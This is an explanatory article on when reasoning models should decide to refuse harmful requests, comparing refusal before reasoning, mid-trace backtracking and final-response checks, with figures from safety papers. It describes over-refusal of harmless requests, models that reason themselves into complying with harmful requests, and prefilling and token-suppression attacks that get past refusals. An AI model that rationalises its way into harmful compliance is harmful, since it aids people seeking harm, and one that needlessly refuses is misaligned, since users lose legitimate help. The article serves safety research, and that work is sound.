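# Where in a Long Reasoning Trace a Refusal Decision Should Happen

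## How a reasoning model produces an answer, and where it can refuse

A refusal is a response in which a language model declines all or part of a request. Developers train models to refuse requests when answering could help someone do serious harm, and to answer nearly everything else. An ordinary chat model starts its answer at once, so its first few words usually show whether it will refuse. A reasoning model first writes a long chain of thought, called the reasoning trace, and then a final response for the user. It can refuse before it reasons, partway through the trace, or when it writes the response. Researchers disagree about which point is best and about when models actually decide.

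### Writing one token at a time

Language models read and write text in tokens, each a word or part of a word, from a fixed vocabulary. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens for gpt-oss, a pair of reasoning models that anyone can download and run. In autoregressive generation, the model uses all the text so far, including the user's prompt and its own output, to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software draws one token from those probabilities and appends it, and the model runs again on the longer text. Every token depends on all the earlier ones, so an unlucky opening can affect everything after it. Because the draw is usually random, the same model may refuse a request on one run and answer it on the next. To measure this variation, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) sampled up to 25 responses to each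 request in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*.

The same process produces the trace. Traces "really are just text", writes the software developer Armin Ronacher in *What Is Reasoning* (2026). Training has taught the model to do its scratch work first and to mark where that work ends. In gpt-oss, the trace goes into a channel labelled "analysis" and the response into one labelled "final", and the surrounding software uses those labels to separate them. Traces can run from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands, according to OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*.

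A little notation helps. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) uses C for the context (the prompt and any earlier conversation), R for the trace and A for the answer. The probability of a given trace and answer is then

P(R, A | C) = P(R | C) × P(A | C, R)

and the chance of a refusal is an average over all the traces the model might have written:

P(refusal | C) = Σ P(R | C) × P(refusal | C, R), summed over R.

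Suppose that, for a given prompt, a model writes one reasoning trace 70% of the time and refuses after it in 95% of cases. The other 30% of the time, it writes a different trace and refuses in 10% of cases. Its overall refusal rate is about 70% (0.665 + 0.03). A developer could raise that rate by changing which traces the model writes or what it does after them. If refusal depended only on the prompt, the rate would be the same after either trace.

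Companies that sell access to their models mostly hide the trace. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the documentation for its Claude models, no setting returns the raw text, and developers get either a summary written by a second model or an empty field. OpenAI also offers only summaries for the models it serves itself, but anyone who runs its gpt-oss models can read their traces in full. OpenAI chose not to train directly on the content of those traces, and it warns developers against showing them to users unfiltered because they may include language that its safety policies would not allow in a response. A refusal in the final response therefore protects less if the user can also read the trace.

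A reasoning model does not always write a single trace followed by a single response. Some recent OpenAI models can write visible text before and between stretches of reasoning. Claude models can reason again between tool calls, or skip reasoning on a simple request.

### One question, stage by stage

A harmless question can have a harmful use. For example, a parent may ask which household cleaners are dangerous to mix, and what happens if someone mixes them, in order to store the bottles safely, while someone else might ask because they want to produce a toxic gas.

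Before writing anything, the model reads the prompt and computes activations for each token. Activations are long lists of numbers that carry the model's working state from one layer of the network to the next. They may already make the model more likely to answer or to refuse.

The first sentence of the trace might then describe someone worried about safety under the sink, or someone asking how to make poison gas. Both are fair paraphrases of the question, but they make different continuations likely.

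In the body of the trace, the model can work out what the request involves. It might note that the bottles carry the warnings, that naming the combinations prevents accidents, and that amounts and methods would not help a worried parent. It might also start to draft those amounts and then drop them. Abandoning generated text and writing a safe replacement is called backtracking.

The model switches to the response by writing the marker that closes the trace, then begins the text meant for the user. It usually follows the plan in the trace, though the mechanism doesn't force it to. In the cleaners example, a good response lists the dangerous pairs and explains the risk, and a flat refusal would be a mistake.

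In the last stage, the provider's software sends the response to the user, often token by token as the model writes it, and may check it on the way.

For an ordinary chat model, Yamaguchi and colleagues place the refusal decision between the prompt and the response, the only place it can happen. For a reasoning model, they say it could happen between the prompt and the trace, at any point within the trace, or between the trace and the response.

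### Three meanings of "when"

An "early" refusal can mean that the decision forms early inside the model, that the model puts it into words early, or that it takes effect early for the user. These can happen at very different times. Suppose a model's activations make a refusal nearly certain by the tenth token of the trace, refusing is first mentioned at token 400, and the response starts at token 900. At 100 tokens a second, the refusal is nearly certain after a tenth of a second, but the user waits nine seconds for it.

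The moment when a decision forms is the hardest of these to observe, and researchers have to infer it. One tool is prefilling, which means starting a model's output with text it did not generate and letting it continue. Yamaguchi and colleagues prefilled the first sentence of a small reasoning model's trace. For one harmful request, the average compliance score over 15 runs was 0.98 with one sentence and 0.00 over 15 runs with another that meant almost the same thing. Developers also use prefilling in training, and attackers use it to get past a model's refusal.

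The other tool is the probe, a small classifier, usually linear, that takes a model's activations as input. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds the results to give a score. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) trains a probe on examples of refusal and non-refusal, then uses it to score the model's tendency to refuse at each token of the prompt and trace. A high score means the activations contain information about refusing, but it doesn't show that the model acts on that information.

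In at least one model, detecting that a request is harmful and settling on a refusal look like separate steps. *What the model knows but does not say* (Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues, 2026) used a second model to translate the activations of Gemma-3-27B, a Google model without a reasoning trace, into plain language. While Gemma was still reading, the translations showed a safety concern for 11 of the 14 harmful medical requests it went on to refuse, and for none of 20 harmless ones. They also showed a concern for the six harmful requests it went on to answer. Explicit refusal appeared during reading in only 5 of the 14 refused cases, but in all 14 once Gemma was writing. The sample is small, and the translations may include ideas that were not in the activations.

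Finding the point at which a response puts a refusal into words requires a rule. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) uses the first clause in which the assistant says it cannot or will not do all or part of the task. A remark that something is illegal or harmful does not count by itself. Under this rule, a response that lectures the user and changes the subject contains no refusal, even though the user has not received what they asked for.

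That last fact matters for the moment of effect. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sorted responses into full, partial and non-compliance by what the model delivered, because models sometimes announce a refusal and then provide the content anyway, or agree to provide it and then don't.

### A refusal by the model and a stop from outside

Many providers run separate classifiers alongside the model, and these can also withhold an answer. Streaming classifiers, for example, score an answer as it is being written and can stop it before the end. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* distinguishes three outcomes that a user might confuse. When the model itself refuses, the developer receives ordinary text. When a streaming classifier stops the answer, the response carries the stop reason "refusal". When a request fails an input check, the developer gets an error code.

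A classifier can stop a response before the model has produced any output or partway through. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* tells developers to discard any partial text, but a user watching the screen may already have read it. Developers can also have the declined request passed to another Claude model, so the user may still get an answer. The same page says that harmless work in security or the life sciences can trigger the classifiers. Ronacher had a similar problem when OpenAI's safety filters kept GPT-5.6 Terra from checking the spelling of his post about reasoning traces, so he used Kimi, a Chinese model, instead.

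Whether a safety filter or the model itself stopped a response affects what a study should count as a refusal. In the test by Li and colleagues, an error showed that a safety filter had blocked the request in 2% of cases, and those cases don't show how the model would have replied. Inspect, the testing software from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), logs classifier stops under a separate stop reason, "content_filter". Researchers who read only the response text could mistake such a stop for an empty answer or a refusal by the model.

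### Two error rates

A system that decides whether to refuse can go wrong in two directions, and each has its own measure:

- Attack success rate = harmful requests the model complies with ÷ all harmful requests
- Over-refusal rate = harmless requests the model refuses ÷ all harmless requests

Lower is better for both rates. Despite its name, the attack success rate here covers plain harmful requests as well as disguised ones. Either rate is easy to reduce to zero if the other is ignored. For example, suppose 10,000 requests arrive, of which 100 are harmful.

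| System | Attack success rate | Over-refusal rate | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0% | 100% | 0 | 9,900 | 1.0% |
| Answers everything | 100% | 0% | 100 | 0 | 99.0% |
| Model A | 10% | 1% | 10 | 99 | 98.9% |
| Model B | 2% | 10% | 2 | 990 | 90.1% |

If attack success is the only measure, a system that never answers scores best. Combining the two errors, wrongly answering and wrongly refusing, into one accuracy figure doesn't fix this, because a system that answers everything then beats Model A. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) shows the same problem in practice, though its questions involve conflicting evidence rather than harm. A system that answers every question there makes 82.6% of its decisions correctly. Llama-3.1-8B scored 82.5% while refusing almost none of the questions it should have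 refused.

Choosing between A and B requires judging how serious the harmful answers are. Model B prevents eight more of them but needlessly refuses 891 more requests, which is a good trade if the eight concern weapons and a bad one if they concern rude jokes. Reducing one kind of error also tends to increase the other on ambiguous requests like the one about cleaners. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) argues that on such requests, a model that avoids all reasoning about safety may refuse needlessly, while one that explores without restraint may comply with something harmful.

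The rates also depend on what counts as complying. Across 16 models and 200 harmful requests, Li and colleagues found 17% full compliance and another 4% partial compliance, so the attack success rate is 17% or 21% depending on whether partial compliance counts. Yamaguchi and colleagues instead scored responses from 0 to 1, taking into account how specific and convincing they were. Neither approach measures real-world harm, and Hauke and colleagues cite a medical benchmark on which attack success and harm to patients diverged substantially.

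### Three positions

Some argue that a model should refuse before it starts reasoning, because it then uses almost no compute and writes no harmful draft that could leak or lead it further towards complying. Opponents reply that such refusals may rest on shallow safety alignment, meaning safety training that changes a model's behaviour mainly in the first few tokens it writes. They also argue that the start of a trace is too early to tell a worried parent asking about a poison from someone planning to use it. They would let the model reason, refuse once it has understood the request, and backtrack if it has already gone wrong. A third group would have the model or a separate classifier decide at the final response, because that is what reaches the user and a doubtful thought in a hidden trace does no harm if the answer is safe. A provider may well combine these positions by refusing the plainest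 cases at once and checking every response at the end. The groups still disagree about how much a developer should trust an early refusal, and how much harmful text a model may write on the way to a safe answer.

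## The case for refusing before reasoning begins

Refusing before reasoning makes the most sense when a request is plainly harmful. The model should decline anyway, so a reasoning trace mostly adds computation and risk. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026) introduces PreSafe, a training method that is the most detailed attempt to make a model decide before it reasons.

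### Harmful drafts and wasted computing

A safe response can follow an unsafe trace. In an example from *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models, Alibaba's open model Qwen3-8B refused to help someone get around drug detection, but its trace had already set out detailed ways to do it. Training the response alone still leaves much unsafe text in the trace. When *Beyond Safe Answers* (2026) removed the part of its training that dealt with the trace, 50.0% of traces were unsafe on WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised harmful requests, and 40.3% were unsafe on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 openly harmful requests. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that several existing training methods also made final answers safer without reliably removing unsafe content from the trace.

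If the model refuses before the trace, there is no draft to leak, which matters most for open models with readable traces.

Refusing before reasoning begins saves computation on each refused request. *HarmThoughts* (2026) collected 1,018 harmful or partly harmful traces from four open models, totaling 56,931 sentences, or about 56 per trace. PreSafe's published refusals are three or four sentences long. Traces that end in a refusal may be shorter than those in *HarmThoughts*, but refusing early still avoids most of the output. Making the decision early adds almost no computation, since the model has to process the prompt anyway.

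Refusing before reasoning begins saves a modest amount of computation across a whole service. If 1% of requests are harmful and they produce outputs of ordinary length, refusing them all without using any computation would reduce the total by about 1%. The reduction would matter more to a provider under automated attack, where one person may send thousands of versions of the same request.

### How reasoning can undo a refusal

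A stronger argument is that reasoning can change the decision for the worse. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) compared chat models with reasoning models made by training those chat models further, mostly on mathematics, science or code. The original models complied with fewer than 5% of StrongREJECT requests, while the reasoning versions complied with 60% to 95%, although the requests were not disguised. One trace, for a request about credit card theft, included the assumption that the user might be a security professional testing a shop's defences, although nothing in the prompt suggested this.

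The models could still recognise harm. In over 85% of the cases where Yong and Bach found this kind of rationalising, the model also correctly described the request as harmful or illegal in its trace. When asked directly, the models classified 95% to 99% of the requests as unsafe. These models might well have refused if they had needed to decide at the end of the prompt.

But rationalising explains only part of the problem. It appeared in 20% to 60% of the traces that led to harmful answers, depending on the model. Training can also remove it without changing when the model decides whether to refuse. Adding as few as 50 examples of safety reasoning to the training data of one 7-billion-parameter model raised its refusal rate on harmful requests above 95%.

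Measurements of model activations also support deciding early. *First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly a model's activations point in a direction associated with refusal. In reasoning models, this signal partly matched that of chat models from the same family while the models read harmful prompts, but it fell sharply at the first token they wrote. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* instead found the drop in the last few tokens of the trace. A decision at the end of the prompt would come before either drop. However, one of the models in *First Token Matters* also showed the first-token drop on harmless prompts, so that drop is not purely a safety failure.

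### Safety with reasoning switched off

Chen and colleagues began PreSafe by testing three DeepSeek distillations with reasoning on and off. These are smaller models trained on the output of DeepSeek's large reasoning model, R1. The table also gives scores on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition for school students.

| Model | StrongREJECT attack success, on → off | WildJailbreak attack success, on → off | AIME 2024 score, on → off |
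|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 70.9% → 3.1% | 79.6% → 24.8% | 50.0% → 19.3% |
| DeepSeek 8B | 32.3% → 3.6% | 71.1% → 27.0% | 40.0% → 14.0% |
| DeepSeek 14B | 53.7% → 0.5% | 66.8% → 14.5% | 56.7% → 21.1% |

With reasoning off, the models were much safer but much worse at mathematics. A developer who wants a reasoning model can't accept that loss, so PreSafe is designed to keep the safer decision and restore the reasoning for harmless requests.

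Chen and colleagues also limited the length of the trace, from 1,024 tokens down to single digits. On StrongREJECT, attack success fell fairly steadily as the limit tightened. On WildJailbreak, it stayed high down to 32 tokens and dropped sharply only when there was almost no trace left. Thirty-two tokens is a sentence or two, which gives a model little room to reason its way out of refusing. For disguised requests, much of the damage seems to come from starting a trace at all, and that is a better argument for deciding first than the length of the reasoning.

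The on/off comparison measures attack success but not over-refusal, so a model that refused more of everything would show the same improvement. The pattern also does not hold for every model. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) found that thinking had mixed effects on safety across most of the models it tested, while Claude Sonnet 4 produced less harmful output in most categories with thinking on.

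### How PreSafe works

The researchers first collect decisions from a safe model, called the teacher, recording 1 if it refuses a query and 0 if it answers. The main experiments used the 7B distillation with reasoning off and DeepSeek-V3, a much larger chat model, as teachers. The researchers then train BERT, an older and far smaller language model from Google, to predict the teacher's decision from the query alone. BERT doesn't have to write a response, so it can label many more queries with little compute. It gives each one a refusal probability, p′.

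Next comes the reasoning model itself. It reads a query, and the training software averages its last-layer activations over the query's tokens. An added linear layer, the auxiliary head, turns that average into a second refusal probability, p. Training pushes p towards p′ by reducing a standard measure of the mismatch, binary cross-entropy, averaged over M queries:

L_align = −(1/M) Σ [p′ log p + (1 − p′) log(1 − p)]

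Suppose BERT gives a query a refusal probability of 0.9. If the head gives 0.2, the loss for that query is 1.47. If the head also gives 0.9, the loss is 0.33, the lowest possible for that target. Training to reduce this loss adjusts the reasoning model as well as the head, which changes how the model represents the prompt before it writes anything.

This would not make the model refuse by itself, because the head has no direct effect on the text. A second loss, L_task, trains the behaviour. It comes from ordinary fine-tuning on examples in which a refusal directly follows a harmful query, while a harmless query leads to a trace and a correct answer. The full loss adds the two:

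L_PreSafe = L_task + λ × L_align

Chen and colleagues set λ, the weight on the second term, to 0.5. The training data contained about 5,000 harmful queries and 3,000 benign ones, and BERT's training used roughly half that amount. GPT-5 generated the data, including harmful requests presented as fiction, role play or research.

After training, the researchers discard both BERT and the head, so the finished model needs no extra computing. It also has no refusal threshold for a developer to adjust. The model has learned to open with a refusal when the prompt looks harmful, but it still samples that opening randomly. When the researchers raised the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, above 0.8, attack success on WildJailbreak climbed markedly. The main tests used a temperature of 0.6.

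### What the training achieved

The researchers trained six models: the three distillations, two Qwen3 models and Skywork-OR1-7B. They measured over-refusal on 500 harmless queries from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions.

| Model | StrongREJECT attack success, before → after | Harmless queries refused, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 66.0% → 5.4% | 4.0% → 11.4% |
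| DeepSeek 8B | 52.9% → 7.1% | 4.4% → 7.0% |
| DeepSeek 14B | 50.6% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 8.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 26.0% → 2.9% | 16.8% → 10.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 26.4% → 4.5% | 11.8% → 10.8% |
| Skywork 7B | 67.0% → 7.0% | 9.0% → 13.8% |

Disguised requests were harder to refuse. PreSafe reduced attack success on WildJailbreak from 51.2–64.4% to 14.0–24.8%. On three sets of ready-made attacks from another benchmark, attack success was at most 6.1%. None of those attacks had been adapted to PreSafe, and none supplied the first words of the model's output, which is a known weak point of early refusals.

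A further test on the 7B model separates the effects of the two losses. Without the auxiliary head, attack success on StrongREJECT was 11.2%, so ordinary fine-tuning accounts for most of the fall from 66.0% to 5.4%. The head matters mainly when the wording hides the harm, as in WildJailbreak, where attack success fell from 64.4% to 53.6% without the head and to 18.8% with it.

Mathematics scores held up reasonably well. The 7B model fell from 50.0% to 46.0% on AIME 2024, about one of its 30 problems, and rose from 89.8% to 90.7% on MATH-500, a larger and easier set. In another run, where each model learned from its own reasoning-off state, the 8B model gained 7.3 points on AIME and the 14B model lost 7.4. AIME has so few problems that these changes show no clear trend.

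PreSafe also did better than two methods that keep the safety decision inside the reasoning. *SafeChain* fine-tunes a model on examples of safe reasoning, but the 7B model trained this way still complied with 45.2% of StrongREJECT requests. *Reasoning-to-Defend* (R2D), by Zhu, Yan and colleagues, trains a model to assess its own safety at each reasoning step. R2D lowered that compliance rate to 16.3%, but attack success on WildJailbreak was 65.0%, no better than with no safety training. It also cut the AIME score to 30.7%, and the six models trained with it refused between 37% and 72% of the harmless queries.

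The exact percentages call for some caution because they depend heavily on which language model is the judge. Before any safety training, the 8B model's attack success rate on StrongREJECT was 52.9% with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the judge and 32.3% in the on/off comparison, which used GPT-4o-mini. PreSafe's improvements are large enough to remain despite a difference of that size, but smaller gaps between rival methods may not be.

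### Judging a request from the prompt alone

The main objection to PreSafe is that a prompt often leaves unclear what the user intends and what a useful answer would contain, so a decision made at the end of the prompt rests on guesses about both.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) describes a user who claims to be a medical student, gives a long account of a hospital placement, then asks which symptoms suggest chemical exposure in a patient. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused and cited the detailed background as a reason for suspicion. Opus 4.6 answered because the question was harmless whoever asked it. PreSafe's training data could encourage Sonnet 4.5's mistake. It includes harmful requests that claim a research purpose, and a model that learns to recognize false claims may also learn to distrust true ones.

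On intent, supporters of early refusal can fairly argue that reasoning adds no new facts about the user, so a model that reasons for ten thousand tokens is still guessing who wrote the prompt. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) found that turning reasoning on did not improve both error rates in any of the four open models.

The case for early refusal is weaker on what the response contains. Reasoning can establish what an answer would involve, and sometimes part of that answer is safe to give. In the household cleaners example, the model can name the dangerous pairs and leave out the amounts. PreSafe trains the model only to refuse directly or to reason fully towards an answer, and its published refusals are stock statements that tell the user nothing about the topic.

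Judging by Anthropic's figures, the quality of the model seems to matter as much as the timing of the decision. Extended thinking clearly helped Sonnet 4.5, cutting its refusal rate on harmless prompts with elaborate justifications from 11.69% to 5.32% while barely changing its handling of harmful prompts. But without extended thinking, Opus 4.6 refused only 0.06% of the same harmless prompts and still gave a harmless response to 99.11% of the harmful ones. A good enough model can apparently get nearly all of these cases right without a long trace, although the prompts were synthetic and in English only.

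PreSafe's small models fall far short of that standard. They refused between 7.0% and 13.8% of ordinary Alpaca queries, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this over-refusal is "non-trivial" in some settings. Some of it was present before PreSafe training, when the models refused between 4.0% and 16.8%, and the training lowered the rate for both Qwen3 models. For comparison, Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports a rate of 0.09% on harmless prompts about sensitive subjects, which should be harder than everyday instructions.

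The paper summarises the balance with an F1 score, which combines the share of harmful requests that the model refuses with the share of its refusals that are correct. The 7B model scores 88.9%, up from 48.4%. But 313 of the 813 test queries were harmful, a far higher share than most services would see. If 100 requests in 10,000 were harmful, the same error rates would give an F1 score of about 14%. Across those 10,000 requests, PreSafe would stop 61 more harmful answers than the untrained model and refuse about 730 more harmless requests.

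Alpaca may also be too easy a test, because few of its queries resemble harmful ones. XSTest, another benchmark, includes harmless questions with alarming wording, such as how to kill a process on a computer. When Yang and colleagues tested the untrained 7B model on XSTest, its over-refusal rate was 13.2%. Adding a learned safety token at the start of the trace raised that to 37.2%. Chen and colleagues did not report PreSafe's results on such questions, where a decision based on the prompt alone is most likely to be wrong.

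## The case for refusing partway and recovering

Once a model has written part of its answer, it can check that text instead of guessing from the prompt what the answer will contain. A half-written response to the household cleaners question, for example, shows whether it is straying into amounts and methods. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) hypothesize in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* that it may be easier for a model to verify safety after generating some tokens than to prevent every unsafe answer in advance.

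Disguised requests strengthen the argument. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a request that spelled out a firearm part in unusual characters. A model trained with the paper's method, RECAP, decoded the characters, noted that supplying designs for the part could be illegal, and refused. A model with ordinary training also decoded the request but kept working towards an answer. To refuse before reasoning, a model would have had to decode the characters while reading the prompt.

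The other argument for recovery is that no model gets the first decision right every time. Suppose a model starts towards a harmful answer on 20% of harmful requests and recovers in 80% of those cases. Its attack success rate is then 4% (0.20 × 0.20). Without recovery, it would need to get the first decision right 96% of the time to do as well. Recovery can also help with harmless requests, if a model that has begun to plan a refusal notices that the request is innocent. But the calculation assumes that a disguise that fools the model at first will not also fool it later.

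### Starting the response again

Zhang, Chi and colleagues worked with Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B, which don't produce a reasoning trace, so the text to withdraw was part of the response. They added a special token, RESET, to the vocabulary. After writing RESET, the model starts a new response, and the software later deletes everything before the token. The abandoned draft stays in the model's context while it writes the replacement, which may help it avoid the same problems.

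The first stage of training needs a prompt x, a safe response y⁺ and an unsafe response y⁻. The researchers cut y⁻ at random points until a safety classifier judged the piece before the cut to be unsafe. They wanted the model to reset as soon as a draft turned harmful, but not before it contained any sign of harm. The loss is:

L(θ) = −E[log p(RESET + y⁺ | x + prefix(y⁻))] − E[log p(y⁺ | x)]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, E for an average over the training examples, and p(a | b) for the probability that the model writes a after b. The first term teaches the model to reset and answer safely when it is partway through an unsafe draft. The second is ordinary training on safe responses. The unsafe prefix appears only to the right of the bar, so the model reads it but isn't trained to write it. If the loss also covered the prefix, the model would learn to write harmful openings and then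 withdraw them.

This stage did little by itself, because Llama then reset on only 0.2% of the test prompts. The second stage used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes a preferred response more likely relative to a rejected one. The researchers built two kinds of pair:

- For resetting: prefer prefix(y⁻) + RESET + y⁺ to y⁻.
- Against resetting: prefer y⁺ to prefix(y⁺) + RESET + y⁻.

They then tested the models on 1,033 harmful prompts from four public collections.

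| Model | Violations, ordinary training | Violations, backtracking (first stage only) | Violations, backtracking (both stages) | Prompts with a reset (both stages) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 5.2% | 4.8% | 1.5% | 49.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 10.8% | 9.0% | 6.1% | 60.6% |

The paper's abstract gives Llama's starting rate as 6.1%, as does the 2025 conference version, but the results in both versions give 5.3% after the first stage of ordinary training and 5.2% after the second. The abstract's figure is probably an error, since 6.1% is Gemma's rate with backtracking. According to the results, backtracking cut Llama's violations from about 54 prompts to about 15, a factor of three and a half rather than four.

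Llama reset far more often than necessary. When the researchers made RESET very unlikely by lowering its score before sampling, violations only doubled, to about 3%, so most resets were not preventing violations. In one published example, the model declined a request, reset, and declined again. The preference pairs may be part of the cause, because they discourage replacing a safe draft with an unsafe response but not with another safe one.

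On harmful prompts, these resets delayed the first useful text by about a second on average and cut throughput (useful tokens generated per second) by about 12%. Resets were rare enough on ordinary prompts to leave throughput almost unchanged. A small penalty on RESET recovered most of the lost speed at a similar level of safety.

Recovery helped more when sampling was more random. At a temperature of 1, the ordinary Llama model's violation rate rose to 14.4%, while the backtracking model's rose to 2.8%. With ten attempts at each prompt, the ordinary model produced at least one unsafe response for 66% of prompts and the backtracking model for 16%. PreSafe's early refusals also weakened as the temperature rose, so recovery might help there too.

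Results against deliberate attacks were more mixed. When an attacker supplied the opening words of the response, backtracking cut Llama's attack success rate from 85.0% to 2.6%. An attack designed to suppress the RESET token still succeeded 21.0% of the time. The most effective attack used long, automatically optimised prompts that resembled hand-written ones. It succeeded on 37.0% of prompts, even though the model reset on 84.5%. The model failed to reset on only 15.5%, so on at least 21.5% it reset and its second attempt was also unsafe.

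### Withdrawing only the harmful part

A full reset wastes a long, useful answer that contains one bad sentence. Sel, Li and colleagues (2025), in *BSAFE*, trained models to replace only the offending passage. The model writes a token that signals a correction, repeats the offending words, writes a second token, gives a safe substitute and continues. The software uses the repeated words to find the passage to remove. Each policy can have its own tokens, so a developer building a tool for researchers could make corrections for toxic language more likely and switch off those for medical information.

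In one test, Gemma 2 9B had to continue 100 responses that began helpfully and then turned harmful. It continued the harmful content in 52% of cases after ordinary instruction tuning, 45% after Qi and colleagues' training on recovery examples (a reset method, but not the RESET token), and 9% after BSAFE. The test responses had much the same form as BSAFE's training data, so the comparison probably overstates BSAFE's advantage.

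BSAFE left mathematics scores almost unchanged but made ordinary answers worse. In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026) found that a model trained on BSAFE-style data won only 28.2% of comparisons with a standard model on chat prompts. They built new data by inserting harmful passages into good answers from the model they meant to train. Because the original answer supplies the right continuation, the model can learn to recover in its own style. Training on this data, which they call BSAFE+, raised the win rate to 49.4%.

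They also shortened the correction itself. The model writes the type of violation and the number of tokens to remove. If it has just written a 12-token insult, it writes a command to go back 12 tokens and continues from there. This took about 73 fewer tokens per correction than repeating and editing the passage, which saved roughly three seconds on a hosted model.

After supervised training, the model practises on its own output while a second language model, the critic, looks for violations. The rewards are:

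| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Writes a safe response without backtracking | +1.0 |
| Writes a violation and leaves it in | −1.0 |
| Withdraws text that was safe | −0.5 |
| Withdraws a violation and continues safely and usefully | +1.0 |
| Withdraws a violation but continues badly | −0.2 |

The −0.5 reward discourages the needless resets seen with RESET. The rewards also penalize a failed repair much less than no repair, which encourages the model to attempt one. But a successful repair earns as much as never writing the violation, so the rewards do little to deter harmful text that the model is likely to withdraw.

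On harmful queries from LMSYS, a collection of real chatbot conversations, the attack success rate was 24–28% for ordinary models, 14–17% after BSAFE+ training and 1–2% after the full method. One trained model's rate rose from 1% to 18% when the researchers blocked all backtracking, and to 7% when they blocked it only in the middle of a response. Most of this model's safety therefore depended on correcting itself, and a substantial part on doing so partway through a response. Scores on four benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics barely changed, but those benchmarks contain few harmless questions that sound harmful.

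### Asking again during the answer

*Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to get a second refusal decision without retraining the model. Chat software places a short header before the model's response to mark whose turn it is, and safety training teaches models to refuse immediately after this header. If the software inserts the same header again partway through a response, the model tends to reassess the conversation.

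In the simpler version of the method, called rethinking, the software copies the generation in progress at intervals, for example every 100 tokens. It inserts the header into the copy and lets the model generate up to 20 more tokens there. If those tokens contain a refusal, the software returns it and ends the response. Otherwise, it discards the copy and the original continues. The other version applies a linear probe to the model's activations at the inserted header, without generating extra tokens. Each check takes only about 25 milliseconds because the model has already processed the earlier text.

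The same work offers the most direct evidence that harm becomes easier to recognise as a response grows longer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the activations at the header for harmful and harmless conversations overlapped just after the prompt, then steadily separated over the course of the response. The activations at the latest ordinary token instead became harder to tell apart. Apparently the model accumulates information about harm as it writes, but that information is hard to read until something prompts a judgement.

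This gives the hypothesis only limited support. The later decision is more accurate partly because a harmful response already contains some harm by its 200th token, and recognising harm in text is easier than predicting it from a prompt.

The method works very well for stopping a response that has gone wrong. Gemma 2 9B was given the first 500 tokens of various harmful responses to continue. Without rethinking or the probe, it refused at most 1.3% of the time on each of four benchmarks. It refused 79–94% of the time with rethinking and at least 99.7% with the probe. Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time after 100 such tokens, and rethinking raised its rate above 95% even after 500. However, rethinking depends on the model's earlier safety training, and it did worse on a DeepSeek distillation, where the probe still caught nearly all harmful responses.

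The probe flagged only 0.4% of the harmless but alarming-sounding questions in XSTest, compared with 6.2% for rethinking. Gemma itself refused 14.0% of those questions, and neither version of Any-Depth Alignment corrects that, because the method can add refusals but not remove them.

### Reasoning models follow a bad start

Reasoning models may need this too, even though they often stop to reconsider when solving mathematics problems. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, found that noticing a mistake and recovering from it are different skills. When they showed DeepSeek distillations a passage of reasoning about an unrelated question, most correctly called it unhelpful. When they inserted such a passage into the models' own traces, the models tended to continue it, and their scores fell sharply. Adding a cue to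 think again helped with some kinds of error, but scores stayed well below those from a fresh start. Short irrelevant passages misled larger models more easily than smaller ones.

Peng and colleagues ran a similar test on safety. They collected the reasoning traces that the smallest DeepSeek distillation (1.5B parameters) wrote for StrongREJECT's harmful requests, and made other models continue from the first 200 words of each. They repeated the test with traces from the 32B distillation, the safest in the family. The table gives the percentage of responses judged safe, which is roughly 100% minus the attack success rate.

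| Model that continues | Its own reasoning | 200 words from the 1.5B model | 200 words from the 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 1.5B | 14.0% | 13.3% | 51.1% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 35.9% | 20.8% | 63.6% |
| DeepSeek 8B | 57.8% | 45.1% | 71.2% |
| DeepSeek 14B | 67.8% | 47.6% | 69.3% |
| DeepSeek 32B | 72.2% | 35.1% | 74.4% |
| Qwen3 4B | 95.2% | 76.7% | 84.4% |

The unsafe words lowered the scores of the four larger DeepSeek models by an average of 36.4% relative to their original scores. The safer words raised the scores of the four smaller ones by an average of 91.7%, but most of that average comes from the 1.5B model, and the 14B model gained less than two points. Qwen3 4B, which was safer than either source, scored lower with words from either one. A model's safety seems to depend largely on the safety of the reasoning it starts from.

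Supporters of early refusal could take this as a reason to get the opening right, but openings vary from run to run, and some will be bad. *Self-Jailbreaking* showed that a model can recognise harm in its trace and still comply, so models probably need separate training to recover from a bad opening.

### How RECAP trains recovery

Ordinary reinforcement learning lets a model attempt a task many times and makes the better attempts more likely. The model starts every trace itself, so it gets little practice recovering from bad starts it wouldn't have produced. RECAP (Robust Safety Alignment via Counter-Aligned Prefilling) supplies these bad starts as "counter-aligned" reasoning, which leads toward the wrong response.

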